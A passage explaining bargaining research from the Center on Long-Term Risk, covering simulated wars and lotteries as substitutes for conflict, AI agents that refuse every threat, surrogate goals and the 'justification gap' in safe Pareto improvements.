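The Center on Long-Term Risk's alternative is a simulated war. The two states bargain as before, but if they fail to agree, they accept the simulated result instead of fighting. DiGiovanni and colleagues give a simpler example, a lottery with the same odds as the war. In the earlier example of two states disputing a territory, war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, while the lottery is worth 60 to A and 40 to B.

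However, the loser of the lottery gets nothing and could still fight. War is worth 30 to B, so if B loses, it will fight unless something binds it to the result. The two states also have to agree on the odds, and each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. The Center cites single combat and counting coup as precedents, though with important differences. In single combat, champions fought in place of armies, and in counting coup, Plains warriors in North America won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him.

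### Never giving in

Bob could instead make his agent refuse every threat. If Alice knows this and cares only about money, she won't threaten him, and he loses nothing, compared with $20 under a surrogate goal. But if she threatens him anyway and carries out the threat, he loses the full $60. So refusing is better only if it prevents more than two thirds of the threats.

Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a policy of refusing threats harms Alice, while a surrogate goal doesn't. If Bob's agent refuses, Alice loses the $25 she expected to gain, so she has a reason to fight the policy, for example by committing to the threat before she learns of it. An agent that never gives in to threats also needs a good definition of a threat. If Bob owes a supplier money and the supplier warns that it will sue, his agent should probably pay.

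Caspar Oesterheld raised a related problem, which the Center on Long-Term Risk calls the justification gap. A safe Pareto improvement is at least as good as what the agents would have done by default, but another policy might be better still. Losing $20 is better for Bob than losing $50, but worse than losing nothing. A surrogate goal makes most sense if he can't convince people that his agent will always refuse, although he then has to convince them that it cares about burning money.
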